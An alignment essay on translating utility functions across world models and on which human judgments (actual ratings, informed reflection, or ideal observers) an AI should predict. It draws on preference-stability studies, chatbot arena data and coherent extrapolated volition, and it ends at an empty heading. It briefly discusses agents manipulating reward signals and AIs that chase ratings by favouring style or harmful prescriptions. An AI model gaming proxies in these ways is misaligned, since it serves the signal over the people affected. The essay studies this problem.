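# Actual or idealized human judgments: what a value-preserving abstraction should predict

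## Translating a utility function by predicting human judgments

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, and an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action whose possible results have the highest average number. To compare actions this way, the agent needs a world model, which represents the states the world can be in and how they change. A person who writes a utility function by hand uses the terms of one particular world model. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, those terms may be missing from it, and the utility function would then assign no numbers to the states in the new model.

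De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. One way to resolve it is to predict what humans would say about the outcomes in the new model, and to make the new utility function depend only on those judgments. An outcome here is one complete state or history of the world. The resulting utility function then depends on whose judgments are predicted and how much the judges know when they make them.

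*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a standard example of the crisis, in which an AI's only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks precise, because diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. In the world model they build, carbon atoms are basic objects with the type number 6, and the utility function counts type-6 objects with bonds to four other type-6 objects. Then the AI learns about protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new world model contains no type-6 objects, so the count is zero whatever the AI does.

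A person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. The AI has no rule that lets it draw this conclusion, but it would still act. If its utility is the same in every likely world, those worlds don't affect how it ranks its actions, so its choices depend on the small probability it still gives to worlds where carbon atoms are basic. One such world might contain a giant computer, made of basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's sensors. The AI would then choose its actions for their effect on diamonds in that world.

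De Blanc considered avoiding the problem by defining utility over the agent's sensor inputs, which stay the same when the world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximizing the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and manipulating the signal may be easier for the agent than changing the world.

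### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

De Blanc instead translates the utility function from an old model O₀ to a new model O₁, each with a finite number of hidden states. At every time step, a model receives the agent's action, moves to a state with some probability, and outputs a sensor reading whose probability depends only on that state. A table of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x and a single table of output probabilities A completely specify a model. The two models' hidden states may have nothing in common. The actions and sensor readings stay the same because they belong to the agent's body, and de Blanc bases the translation on them.

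He looks for a stochastic function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so a new state that falls between two old ones can map to each with probability 1/2. He also looks for a function in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

The functions φ and φ⁻¹, which translate states of the new model into the old one and back, should make the two models agree about the effects of actions. Translating a new state into the old model, applying action x there, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should approximate T₀ˣ. The models should also agree about sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly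 one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of functions with the smallest total mismatch.

The last step is to compose φ with the old utility function U, which gives the new utility function U∘φ. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by the probabilities that φ assigns to those states.

He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs of a simple search, φ mapped each end to the matching end, the second place to the old second place and the fourth to the old third. It mapped the middle place, which has no natural counterpart, to the old second and third places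 with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The composed utility function is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

The result looks less reassuring with a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same φ would have given the new middle place a utility of about 0.5. That may be right, but the number comes from fitting one transition table to another, and nobody has asked whether standing in the middle is half as good as standing in the second place.

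De Blanc called the method ad hoc, noted that it is intractable for large models, and reported that the search had found several local optima. A better search could deal with the local optima, but not with ties between equally good choices of φ. Suppose that the old model has two states for a sealed box, one with a diamond inside and one with a piece of glass. No action opens the box, and no sensor reading tells the two states apart. The utility function gives the diamond 1 and the glass 0. The new model, in terms of nuclei and electrons, also has two such states. A φ that sends diamond to diamond and a φ that sends diamond to glass then have the same total mismatch but yield opposite utility functions. The names of the states cannot break the tie, because de Blanc requires that the labels make no difference.

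Learning hidden-state models from data has a related limit. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, constructed two models that give the same probability to every sequence of observations under any sequence of actions, yet differ in how their hidden states change. An agent could not tell from its observations alone which of the two to translate into. Extra conditions can remove some of this ambiguity. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, bound the error in a learned model by how well it fits the data. For models with no more hidden states than possible observations, they assume that different distributions over hidden states always produce different distributions over observations, an assumption the sealed box violates. Even with this assumption,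 they recover the states only up to a relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee one model's hidden variables are a function of another's, but many things people value may not meet them.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that a state description can keep everything that helps predict future observations and still drop distinctions that affect reward.

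*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading*, an essay from the same community as the diamond example, goes further and argues that no formal answer exists. Suppose an agent has learned from examples that carbon-12 in diamond form is good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. When it encounters carbon-13, it can treat the new isotope like carbon-12 or like any other element. Both policies fit everything it has learned, so a method that picks one must add an assumption from outside the examples. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, that purpose determines how it should treat carbon-13, as would any wishes its designers have about how its goals should extend. The essay concludes that designers have to work out how they would want the agent to behave.

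*Ontology identification* makes the same point with a harder case. Once "person" means a certain arrangement of neural parts and abilities instead of a basic object, somebody has to judge whether a chimpanzee, which has some of the parts but not others, counts as a person, because no transition table contains the answer.

### Grouping outcomes by judgment

If the translation depends on human values anyway, it can start from them. Let w be an outcome as the new world model describes it, and let the prediction target Y be some human judgment about outcomes, such as a rating or a verdict of good or bad. The AI estimates P(Y|w), the probability of each possible judgment given the outcome, and treats two outcomes w and w′ as the same exactly when P(Y|w) = P(Y|w′). This partitions the outcomes into groups, called cells. If Y captures what matters, the partition is a value-preserving abstraction,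 a simplified description that keeps every difference relevant to value and drops the rest.

The rule predates its use here and is not specific to values. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, discuss it for any input X and any output Y, and note that the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon had arrived at essentially the same construction while trying to explain causation. They state that no other partition of the inputs predicts Y better, and that none that predicts Y equally well is simpler. In statistical terms, the cells form a minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest description of X that loses no information about Y.

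A small medical case shows why. An old world model contained patients, medicines and recoveries. The new one adds viruses, bacteria and the genes that make bacteria resistant to drugs. A patient with a cough and a sore throat consults a doctor by video. The cause is a virus, so an antibiotic cannot help, and she recovers within the week whatever the doctor does. Four outcomes are possible, each a course of events with her own judgment of it left out:

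- w₁: the doctor prescribes nothing.
- w₂: the doctor prescribes an antibiotic, and it harms no one.
- w₃: the doctor prescribes an antibiotic, and ten days later it gives her a severe rash.
- w₄: the doctor prescribes an antibiotic, which does her no harm, but resistant bacteria spread from her to a stranger, who spends a month in hospital.

Let Y be whether she gives the doctor five stars at the end of the call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she does so with probability 0.5 if she gets no prescription and 0.9 if she gets one. The rash and the stranger's illness happen later, so they cannot affect her rating. The rule therefore yields two cells, {w₁} and {w₂, w₃, w₄}.

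Suppose the four outcomes are equally likely. Someone who knows which outcome occurred still has 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the rating, on average. Someone who knows only the cell has the same uncertainty, so the merger loses no information about the rating, although identifying the cell takes only 0.81 bits on average, compared with 2 for the outcome. Dividing the outcomes instead into {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄} leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, because it groups a visit that has a 0.5 chance of five stars with one that has a 0.9 chance. Putting all four outcomes into a single cell leaves 0.72 bits.

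If a cell contains outcomes with different values of P(Y|w), it gives only an average of those values, which is wrong for at least some of the outcomes. Any partition that loses no information about Y therefore keeps such outcomes in separate cells, so each of its cells lies inside a cell of the partition above. It can split those cells further, as {w₁}, {w₂}, {w₃, w₄} does, but it cannot merge them.

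Y changes if we ask the same patient the same question a month later, when she has had time to get the rash but has heard nothing about viruses or the stranger. She still rates a visit without a prescription lower than one with a harmless prescription, and she rates the visit that led to the rash lowest. The cells are now {w₁}, {w₂, w₄} and {w₃}. The world model, the outcomes and their probabilities have not changed.

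This dependence is familiar in other fields. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore point out that a physicist's choice of what to measure in a system determines how its microscopic states are divided into groups. Two such divisions may be the same, one may be finer than the other, or they may cut across each other. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of ways to simplify an environment. The fine end of the hierarchy treats two states as the same only if they yield the same rewards and lead to equivalent states, while the coarse end requires only that the best action be the same in both.

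A partition determines only which outcomes must have the same utility, not what that utility is. If people would judge a new outcome the same way as an old one, the new outcome can take the old one's utility, as long as the old utility function gave equal utilities to outcomes that people judge alike. If no old outcome matches, the utility has to come from the judgments themselves, for instance from the expected rating.

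The requirement of exact equality must also be loosened in practice, because two estimated probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal and the rule would merge almost nothing. The information-bottleneck method, which Shalizi and Crutchfield compare with the exact rule, gives up a little accuracy about Y for a simpler description. For each bit of description saved, it allows a loss of up to 1/β bits of information about Y, where β is a parameter. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the choice of β ad hoc. Where Y stands for human values, it is also a moral choice, because it determines how small a difference in judgment the AI may ignore. A rare harm that seldom changes anyone's rating contributes few bits, so the method may discard it.

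### Three candidates for the prediction target

The mathematics works for any Y, so it doesn't determine which Y to use. A person may also have more than one set of judgments. If preferences operate at several layers, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes, it is unclear which layer has authority. There are three main candidates for Y.

Actual ratings are judgments that identified people have given, or would now give, under ordinary conditions. The star rating the patient gives at the end of the call is an actual rating, and so is the one she gives a month later. The example is partly real. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, a study of adult visits for upper respiratory infections, found that the odds of a five-star rating were higher when the patient received a prescription, whether for an antibiotic or for something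 else. Viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections, so many of those antibiotics probably did the patients little good. The study is observational and does not show that the prescriptions caused the higher ratings, but an AI that only has to predict ratings can use the correlation anyway.

Reflective judgments are those that particular people would give with full information and after reflection. Here, they are the judgments the same patient would give after learning that the cause was a virus, what the drug did to her and what happened to the stranger, and after having time to think it over. Saying what she would conclude requires an idealization procedure, a set of specified steps that lead from the actual person to the judge whose verdicts count. These steps specify, for example, which facts she learns and when she may stop reflecting.

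Some evidence suggests that information alone can shift what people choose. *How outcome prediction could affect patient decision making in knee replacements* reports that decision aids, which set out patients' treatment options, have been found to reduce the share who go on to elective surgery, though such aids fall far short of full information. The gap between actual and idealized judgments also appears outside medicine. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on which human preferences AI should learn, people say they want AI systems to be factually accurate, but when they rate particular answers they favour what feels right given what they already believe.

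Ideal-observer verdicts are the judgments of a hypothetical judge defined by traits such as omniscience and impartiality, rather than by starting from a particular person. This judge knows everything the informed patient knows and more, and gives the stranger's month in hospital the same weight as an equal harm to the patient.

Suppose the patient still judges her treatment by its effect on her, however well informed she is, and the cost of a useless prescription is too small to matter. The four outcomes then compare as follows.

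| Outcome | Her rating at the end of the call | Her judgment, fully informed and after reflection | Verdict of an impartial, omniscient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁: no prescription | five stars with probability 0.5 | good | good |
| w₂: antibiotic, no harm | five stars with probability 0.9 | good | good |
| w₃: antibiotic, rash | five stars with probability 0.9 | bad | bad |
| w₄: antibiotic, stranger in hospital | five stars with probability 0.9 | good | very bad |
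| Cells | {w₁}, {w₂, w₃, w₄} | {w₁, w₂, w₄}, {w₃} | {w₁, w₂}, {w₃}, {w₄} |

An AI that used her star ratings would be indifferent between a harmless prescription and one that puts a stranger in hospital, and would prefer either to no prescription. An AI that predicted her reflective judgments would avoid the rash but still ignore the harm to the stranger. A more public-spirited patient would, on reflection, have set w₄ apart, so her partition would match the impartial judge's. The two patients differ in their values, and more medical information would not necessarily remove that difference.

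The choice between the candidates depends on three questions. The first is how fine each target's distinctions are, since an AI cannot protect a difference that its abstraction leaves out. The second is how well an AI could predict each target. It can check a predicted star rating against the one the patient gives, but it has no ratings from her fully informed self or an omniscient judge. The third is whether idealizing a judge assumes the values that the procedure was supposed to find. For example, requiring the judge to be impartial already assumes that the stranger counts.

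## The case for predicting the ratings people actually give

Anyone can check a prediction about actual ratings by collecting the ratings, which isn't possible for a prediction about the ratings fully informed patients would give. For example, suppose an AI predicts that patients who get a certain treatment give five stars with probability 0.9. If someone collects a thousand of their ratings and only 700 have five stars, the prediction was wrong.

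The check is useful because informed guesses about what people prefer can be badly wrong. Visitors to compar:IA, a French government website, put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The team behind the site, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), thought in *compar:IA* that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found the reverse for answers that filled the screen at once. Against answers that appeared gradually, as the chatbot wrote them, they won only 22% of the votes that picked a winner. Automatic judges can also be wrong about what people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they favoured chatbot answers that drew on stored details of participants' lives over answers that did not, much more often than the 87 participants did.

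Predicting actual ratings also keeps the designer from deciding what people ought to have answered, because a rating counts even if the designer thinks it is foolish. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* similarly states that the site's ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and not the truth of the answers. A defender of actual ratings can admit that people are sometimes ignorant, hasty or selfish. But a designer who corrects for these faults may be wrong about which ratings are faulty, and no later observation would reveal the error.

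People also don't have to be consistent. The grouping rule compares only the probabilities P(Y|w), so if someone approves of an outcome seven times in ten, its approval probability is 0.7.

### What "actual ratings" leaves open

The ratings people actually give are a definite target only once someone has specified who rates what, when and in what format, and how to combine the answers.

compar:IA's voters are whoever visits the site. Termignon and colleagues collect no data on age, education or profession, and they expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. Hiring experts narrows the group without making its members interchangeable. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4%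 of the time. Whoever picks the raters therefore influences the ratings, and the choice is partly one of values.

Raters may also interpret the same label differently. As *Position* points out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference.

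Raters may also skip some of what they rate. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of two chatbot answers so that 300 raters had to uncover it with the mouse. The raters skipped more words towards the end of an answer and in the answer they rejected, so they often seem to have decided partway through. If a description mentions the stranger in hospital only in its last sentence, some raters will miss her and rate the outcome as if she weren't part of it.

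The format matters because people sometimes choose A over B and yet give B the higher score on a numerical scale. A choice between two outcomes also depends on both of them, so it does not directly give P(Y|w) for either. compar:IA fills this gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score β and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Applied to outcomes, the model would put two outcomes with the same score in the same cell. Unlike a simple win rate, it takes the strength of the opponent into account. But it assumes that one number per option explains every comparison, and that assumption fails for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

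When the rating was made changed the cells in the antibiotic example, and timing affects real ratings too. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate 71 of their own chatbot conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them, sometimes because people had meanwhile acted on the advice or checked it.

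The method of combining people's answers can create or remove cells even when the answers stay the same. Suppose 51 people in 100 approve of one outcome and 99 approve of another. If Y is the majority verdict, both outcomes count as approved and share a cell, so an AI with this target cannot distinguish the divisive outcome from the one almost everyone approves of. If Y is the verdict of a randomly chosen person, the probabilities of approval are 0.51 and 0.99, and the outcomes fall in different cells.

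Once someone has made these choices, the ratings are as observable as before. But many different targets are called "actual ratings", and we can't determine by observation which one to predict.

### Whether the ratings express stable judgments

A rating can be observable and still tell an AI little about what the rater values. *Position*, whose full title continues *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, makes this objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. It separates several reasons why the same person may give different answers to the same question:

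- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter but replies because somebody asked. One rater saw a chatbot respond to "Hello" with a routine greeting on three occasions, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Another rater gave a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and both views are reasonable.
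- Some variation follows the wording of the question or the order of the options. One rater gave a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 points for harmfulness, and gave 0 to a request for much the same thing in other technical terms.

*Position* contrasts all of these with genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings and to predict what people do. The listed categories are not sharply separated. The paper describes the reactor ratings as a constructed preference, but elsewhere it treats sensitivity to wording as a separate problem that a model should not learn.

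There is also limited evidence on how common these answers are. In one dataset, *Position* found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because the paper selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions do not show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends partly on the content of the exchange, so a greeting almost automatically counts as something nobody has an opinion about.

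For the grouping rule, non-attitudes do the most harm when an AI uses expected ratings as utilities. The three scores for the greeting average 53, so the AI would prefer the greeting, which the person has no view about, to something the same person steadily rates at 40. The average doesn't show that the scores behind it were arbitrary.

Asking people the same question twice tests stability more directly. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

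Studies of moral judgments have been larger. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. About half of the ratings changed by at least one point on the seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

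Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Their main analysis covers 52 people. They measured stability as how often a person made their more frequent choice for a given pair, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Stability averaged above 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for controversial pairs. Someone with 86% stability on a pair gives the same answer on two random occasions only about 76% of the time.

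Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session's choices and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people on 73.4%, so people were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with others. But part of the disagreement comes from the modelling. When the researchers generated choices from a fixed rule, the models for different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time.

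More factual tasks can give steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. Judging similarity involves fewer conflicting values than choosing who gets a kidney. Together, the studies suggest that people's ratings reflect stable judgments when one option is clearly better, but become unreliable when the options are close.

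### Style and speed in the French arena

Random inconsistency makes ratings harder to predict. A bias that many voters share is a worse problem, because an AI can predict it well and will then treat it as part of what people value.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from compar:IA in which the voter picked a winner. After they accounted for the model that wrote each answer and other features of style, an answer that used one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, which turns an even chance into about 53%. The same lead in variety of vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds, or about 54%. These are correlations, and a varied vocabulary may well be a sign of a better answer.

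Chen and colleagues could separate the effect of a text from the effect of its delivery. When a visitor asked a question that a chatbot on the site had already answered, compar:IA randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one at once, so many of the same texts reached voters both ways. Across 265 such texts, answers won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete and more often incorrect. Extra waiting time did not produce the effect, because among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones gained no detectable advantage.

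If an outcome's description includes how the text reached the screen, the grouping rule puts these two deliveries in different cells, and an AI that maximizes expected ratings will work to produce the animation. If the description leaves the delivery out, the outcome alone does not determine the rating. Let d be everything about a presentation that is not part of the outcome, such as wording, order and speed. Raters then reveal P(Y|w,d), and if the presentation does not depend on the outcome,

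P(Y|w) = Σ_d P(d) P(Y|w,d).

Someone has to choose P(d), how often each presentation occurs. Nobody has yet described an outcome in a new world model to a rater, so there is no ordinary presentation to copy.

### Whether the corrections already idealize

Defenders of actual ratings can reply that survey researchers have dealt with unreliable answers for decades. They can average repeated answers, randomize the order of the options, predict the full distribution of answers, and drop unstable items. A correction is just noise removal if it gives a better estimate of the same target. It starts to idealize if it replaces people's ratings with the ones they would give under conditions someone considers better, or if it discards ratings for falling short of a standard of good judgment.

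Averaging reduces noise when a person's answers vary at random around a stable tendency. If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time and patient B 14% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will favour B only about 5% of the time. The target is still what this person usually says. Averaging cannot remove an error that every answer shares, such as the penalty for instant text.

Averaging a person's old and new answers also goes wrong when she has changed her mind for a reason, because it treats the change as noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see nothing worrying in such changes, which they distinguish from arbitrary ones. Using only the new answer avoids the problem, but if the designer does so because the person has since thought about the matter, the target is already moving towards her reflective judgment.

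Randomizing the order is the least controversial correction, since it gives each order the same weight in P(d) and nobody thinks an outcome is better because it appears on the left. In any case, neither de Langis and colleagues nor Zilinskas and colleagues found a bias towards one position.

Wording is harder to treat this way because someone must first decide which wordings describe the same outcome, though raters can help with that. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the instructions lowered agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement), even though the raters confirmed that the task was the same. A designer who therefore averages ratings over the two wordings puts the raters' general view that the wording makes no difference above the particular ratings in which it did. Most raters would probably accept this mild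 idealization.

Correcting for style goes further. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group behind an older, mainly English-language arena, added the length and formatting of the answers to its Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ_f γ_f Δ_f),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before, Δ_f is the difference between the answers in feature f, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. Ranking by β alone amounts to setting every Δ_f to zero. It predicts how people would vote if the answers had the same style, and no one cast those votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues made a similar adjustment with more features, 36 of 116 chatbots moved at least ten places. Comparisons with outside tests did not show that the new ranking measured ability any better. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it is thorough, and the votes do not separate the two. The researchers recommend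 publishing both rankings, which avoids the choice, but an AI that acts on one utility function has to make it.

Predicting the full distribution of answers stays closest to what people said, and it suits a rule that already works with probabilities. *Position* accepts that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. But different situations can produce the same distribution. In one of the kidney cases, 52.9% of all answers favoured patient A. That could mean that everyone was close to indifferent, or that about half the people firmly favoured each patient. The average stability of 86% in that case shows that many people leaned clearly one way. An AI can learn this only if it predicts a distribution for each person, which requires repeated answers from the same people. Predicting a distribution for each person still doesn't idealize anyone,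 but it leaves open how to turn the distributions into a single utility.

Dropping unstable items changes the target most, even though it looks like routine cleaning. After the repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* set aside the slight preferences and kept 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had preferred one answer. A model that learns from those 291 predicts what people say when they feel strongly.

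When *Position* removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of items. The average harm score also rose, because the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters would not have pushed the average in any particular direction if they had differed from the others only by random error. Some of the difference may be an artefact of the scale, since a person who gives nearly everything 100 points is bound to look consistent. Whatever the cause, a designer who filters out inconsistent raters has decided that consistency makes a judge's verdict count for more, and consistency is a trait one might list for an ideal observer.

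The filter also removes data where an AI needs it most. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people waver between patients they give similar priority, and that these close cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Without them, an AI would have to infer people's hard choices from their easy ones. Some of the wavering may be real indifference, which a model should represent, but the choice still matters to the two patients who need the kidney.

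## The case for predicting what people would judge with full information and reflection

A careful, perfectly consistent rater can still lack important facts about what she is rating. The patient in the antibiotic example has never heard of resistance genes, so her star ratings can't depend on them, however often she is asked. This is a serious gap, because the AI changed its world model in order to represent things the old one left out. The judgments she would make with full information and reflection don't have this gap, because she would be applying her own values to what really happened.

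People's values may also improve as they learn and argue. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that slavery once seemed normal. An AI that predicted the ratings of slave owners would have helped preserve it. He thinks that something people do today may horrify them after further reflection, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school.

### From desires to advice

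Philosophers developed this idea to explain what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) starts from the simplest account, that something is good for a person exactly when she desires it. This account fails when someone wants a strong drug and does not know that it will harm her in the long term. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt therefore counted only the desires a person would still have after full and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

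Facts about the drug may not be enough either, because she may not understand them. To choose between two films, she would have to know how each would affect her, which she may learn only by watching them. In Shemmer's fuller version, a person's good is whatever she would desire if she had full information about every life open to her, could understand it, had experienced all those lives, and reasoned well about how to get what she wants.

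A person's fully informed self would have little in common with the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self enjoys proving complicated theorems. That self's desires have little to do with what makes the labourer's life go well. A patient who knew everything would not want to see a doctor, since she would already know the diagnosis, but the actual patient may need to see one.

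Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to ask the informed self for advice. He held that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation while "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal advisor.

For the grouping rule, Y becomes the advisor's judgment of an outcome that the actual patient has to live with. But Brandt and Railton were explaining what is good for one person, while an AI has to evaluate whole outcomes, including those where strangers fall ill and people disagree about what matters.

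### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal covers everyone. To extrapolate a person's volition, in his sense, is to work out what she would want after certain changes to her knowledge and her mind. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B, and Fred would ask for B if he knew. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, combines such results for the whole of humanity. Four of its conditions change the people whose wishes count:

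- They know more, as Fred does once he learns what the boxes contain.
- They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI follows the hope.
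- They have grown up farther together. The AI models how people would influence one another, instead of what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The other four conditions concern what the AI does with their wishes:

- It acts where the extrapolation converges. Where the result depends on decisions that humanity has not made yet, the AI leaves the options open.
- It acts where people's wishes cohere. This is not a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a slight, confused preference of 60%.
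- It extrapolates as people would wish. A desire counts only if the person would want it to count.
- It interprets the result as people would wish, which may mean rewriting the whole procedure or replacing it.

Yudkowsky describes an extrapolation's quality with three rough measures. Spread is uncertainty about what the person would want. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

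P(Y|w) can express the spread of judgments, but not how far the informed judges have moved from the actual people. Suppose informed selves approve of one outcome with probability 0.8 for reasons the patient would accept at once, and of another with the same probability for reasons she could never understand. The rule puts both outcomes in the same cell. If the AI should be more cautious about the second outcome, Y must also record that distance.

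Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds the political argument that people who disagree about outcomes might still agree on a procedure. In the same way, two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to an AI with the other's number built in, but both could accept one that works out the mass from evidence. The comparison is imperfect, because both physicists are asking about the same electron, while two people's extrapolated wishes may differ.

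Arbital accepts this, and recommends that the AI leave alone whatever people would not agree on. The AI should stop a rival AI from turning everyone into paperclips, but let people choose their own pizza toppings. To protect that choice, the description of an outcome must include who chose the topping, and the judges must care who did. Putting all the toppings in one cell is not enough, because an AI that gives every topping the same utility would still take the choice away for any small gain elsewhere.

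### What idealizing corrects

"Full information and reflection" covers several different changes to a person, and only some of them consist of learning facts about the outcome.

The simplest idealization is correcting a false belief. For example, a patient may want an antibiotic because she thinks it will cure her. If she learns that she has a virus, she will no longer want the drug, but she will still want to get well.

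She may also be wrong about herself. Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motive is goodness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind without learning anything new about shoes. He would do so because he rejects bitterness as a motive. Someone who doesn't reject it might read the same printout and keep campaigning.

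Vividness can change a judgment without adding any facts. The patient may know that a stranger spent a month in hospital and give it little weight until she sits by the bed. However, most things seem more important close up. If she pictures the stranger's month in detail and her own sore throat only vaguely, her judgment will favour the stranger, so someone has to decide what she pictures and in how much detail.

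Facts may not help with incoherent preferences either. One of Arbital's examples is a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could let her choose from all three at once, work out which she would enjoy most, or predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences run in a circle. These methods may lead to different toppings.

Fred wants to kill Steve, but he does not want to have that desire. Removing it seems right, but his wish to be free of hatred is also only a desire, so favouring it needs a justification. Yudkowsky relies on predictions that Fred's wish would grow stronger over the years and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier plan. These predictions can't settle the matter alone, because a Fred with less conscience might be just as appalled that he had let Steve live.

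When the AI corrects a false belief about the outcome, it only supplies facts from its own world model. The other corrections may require designers to favor one part of a person over another. This is partly why it is hard to answer the philosopher David Enoch's question of what justifies idealizing at all.

### Whether one judge could know every life

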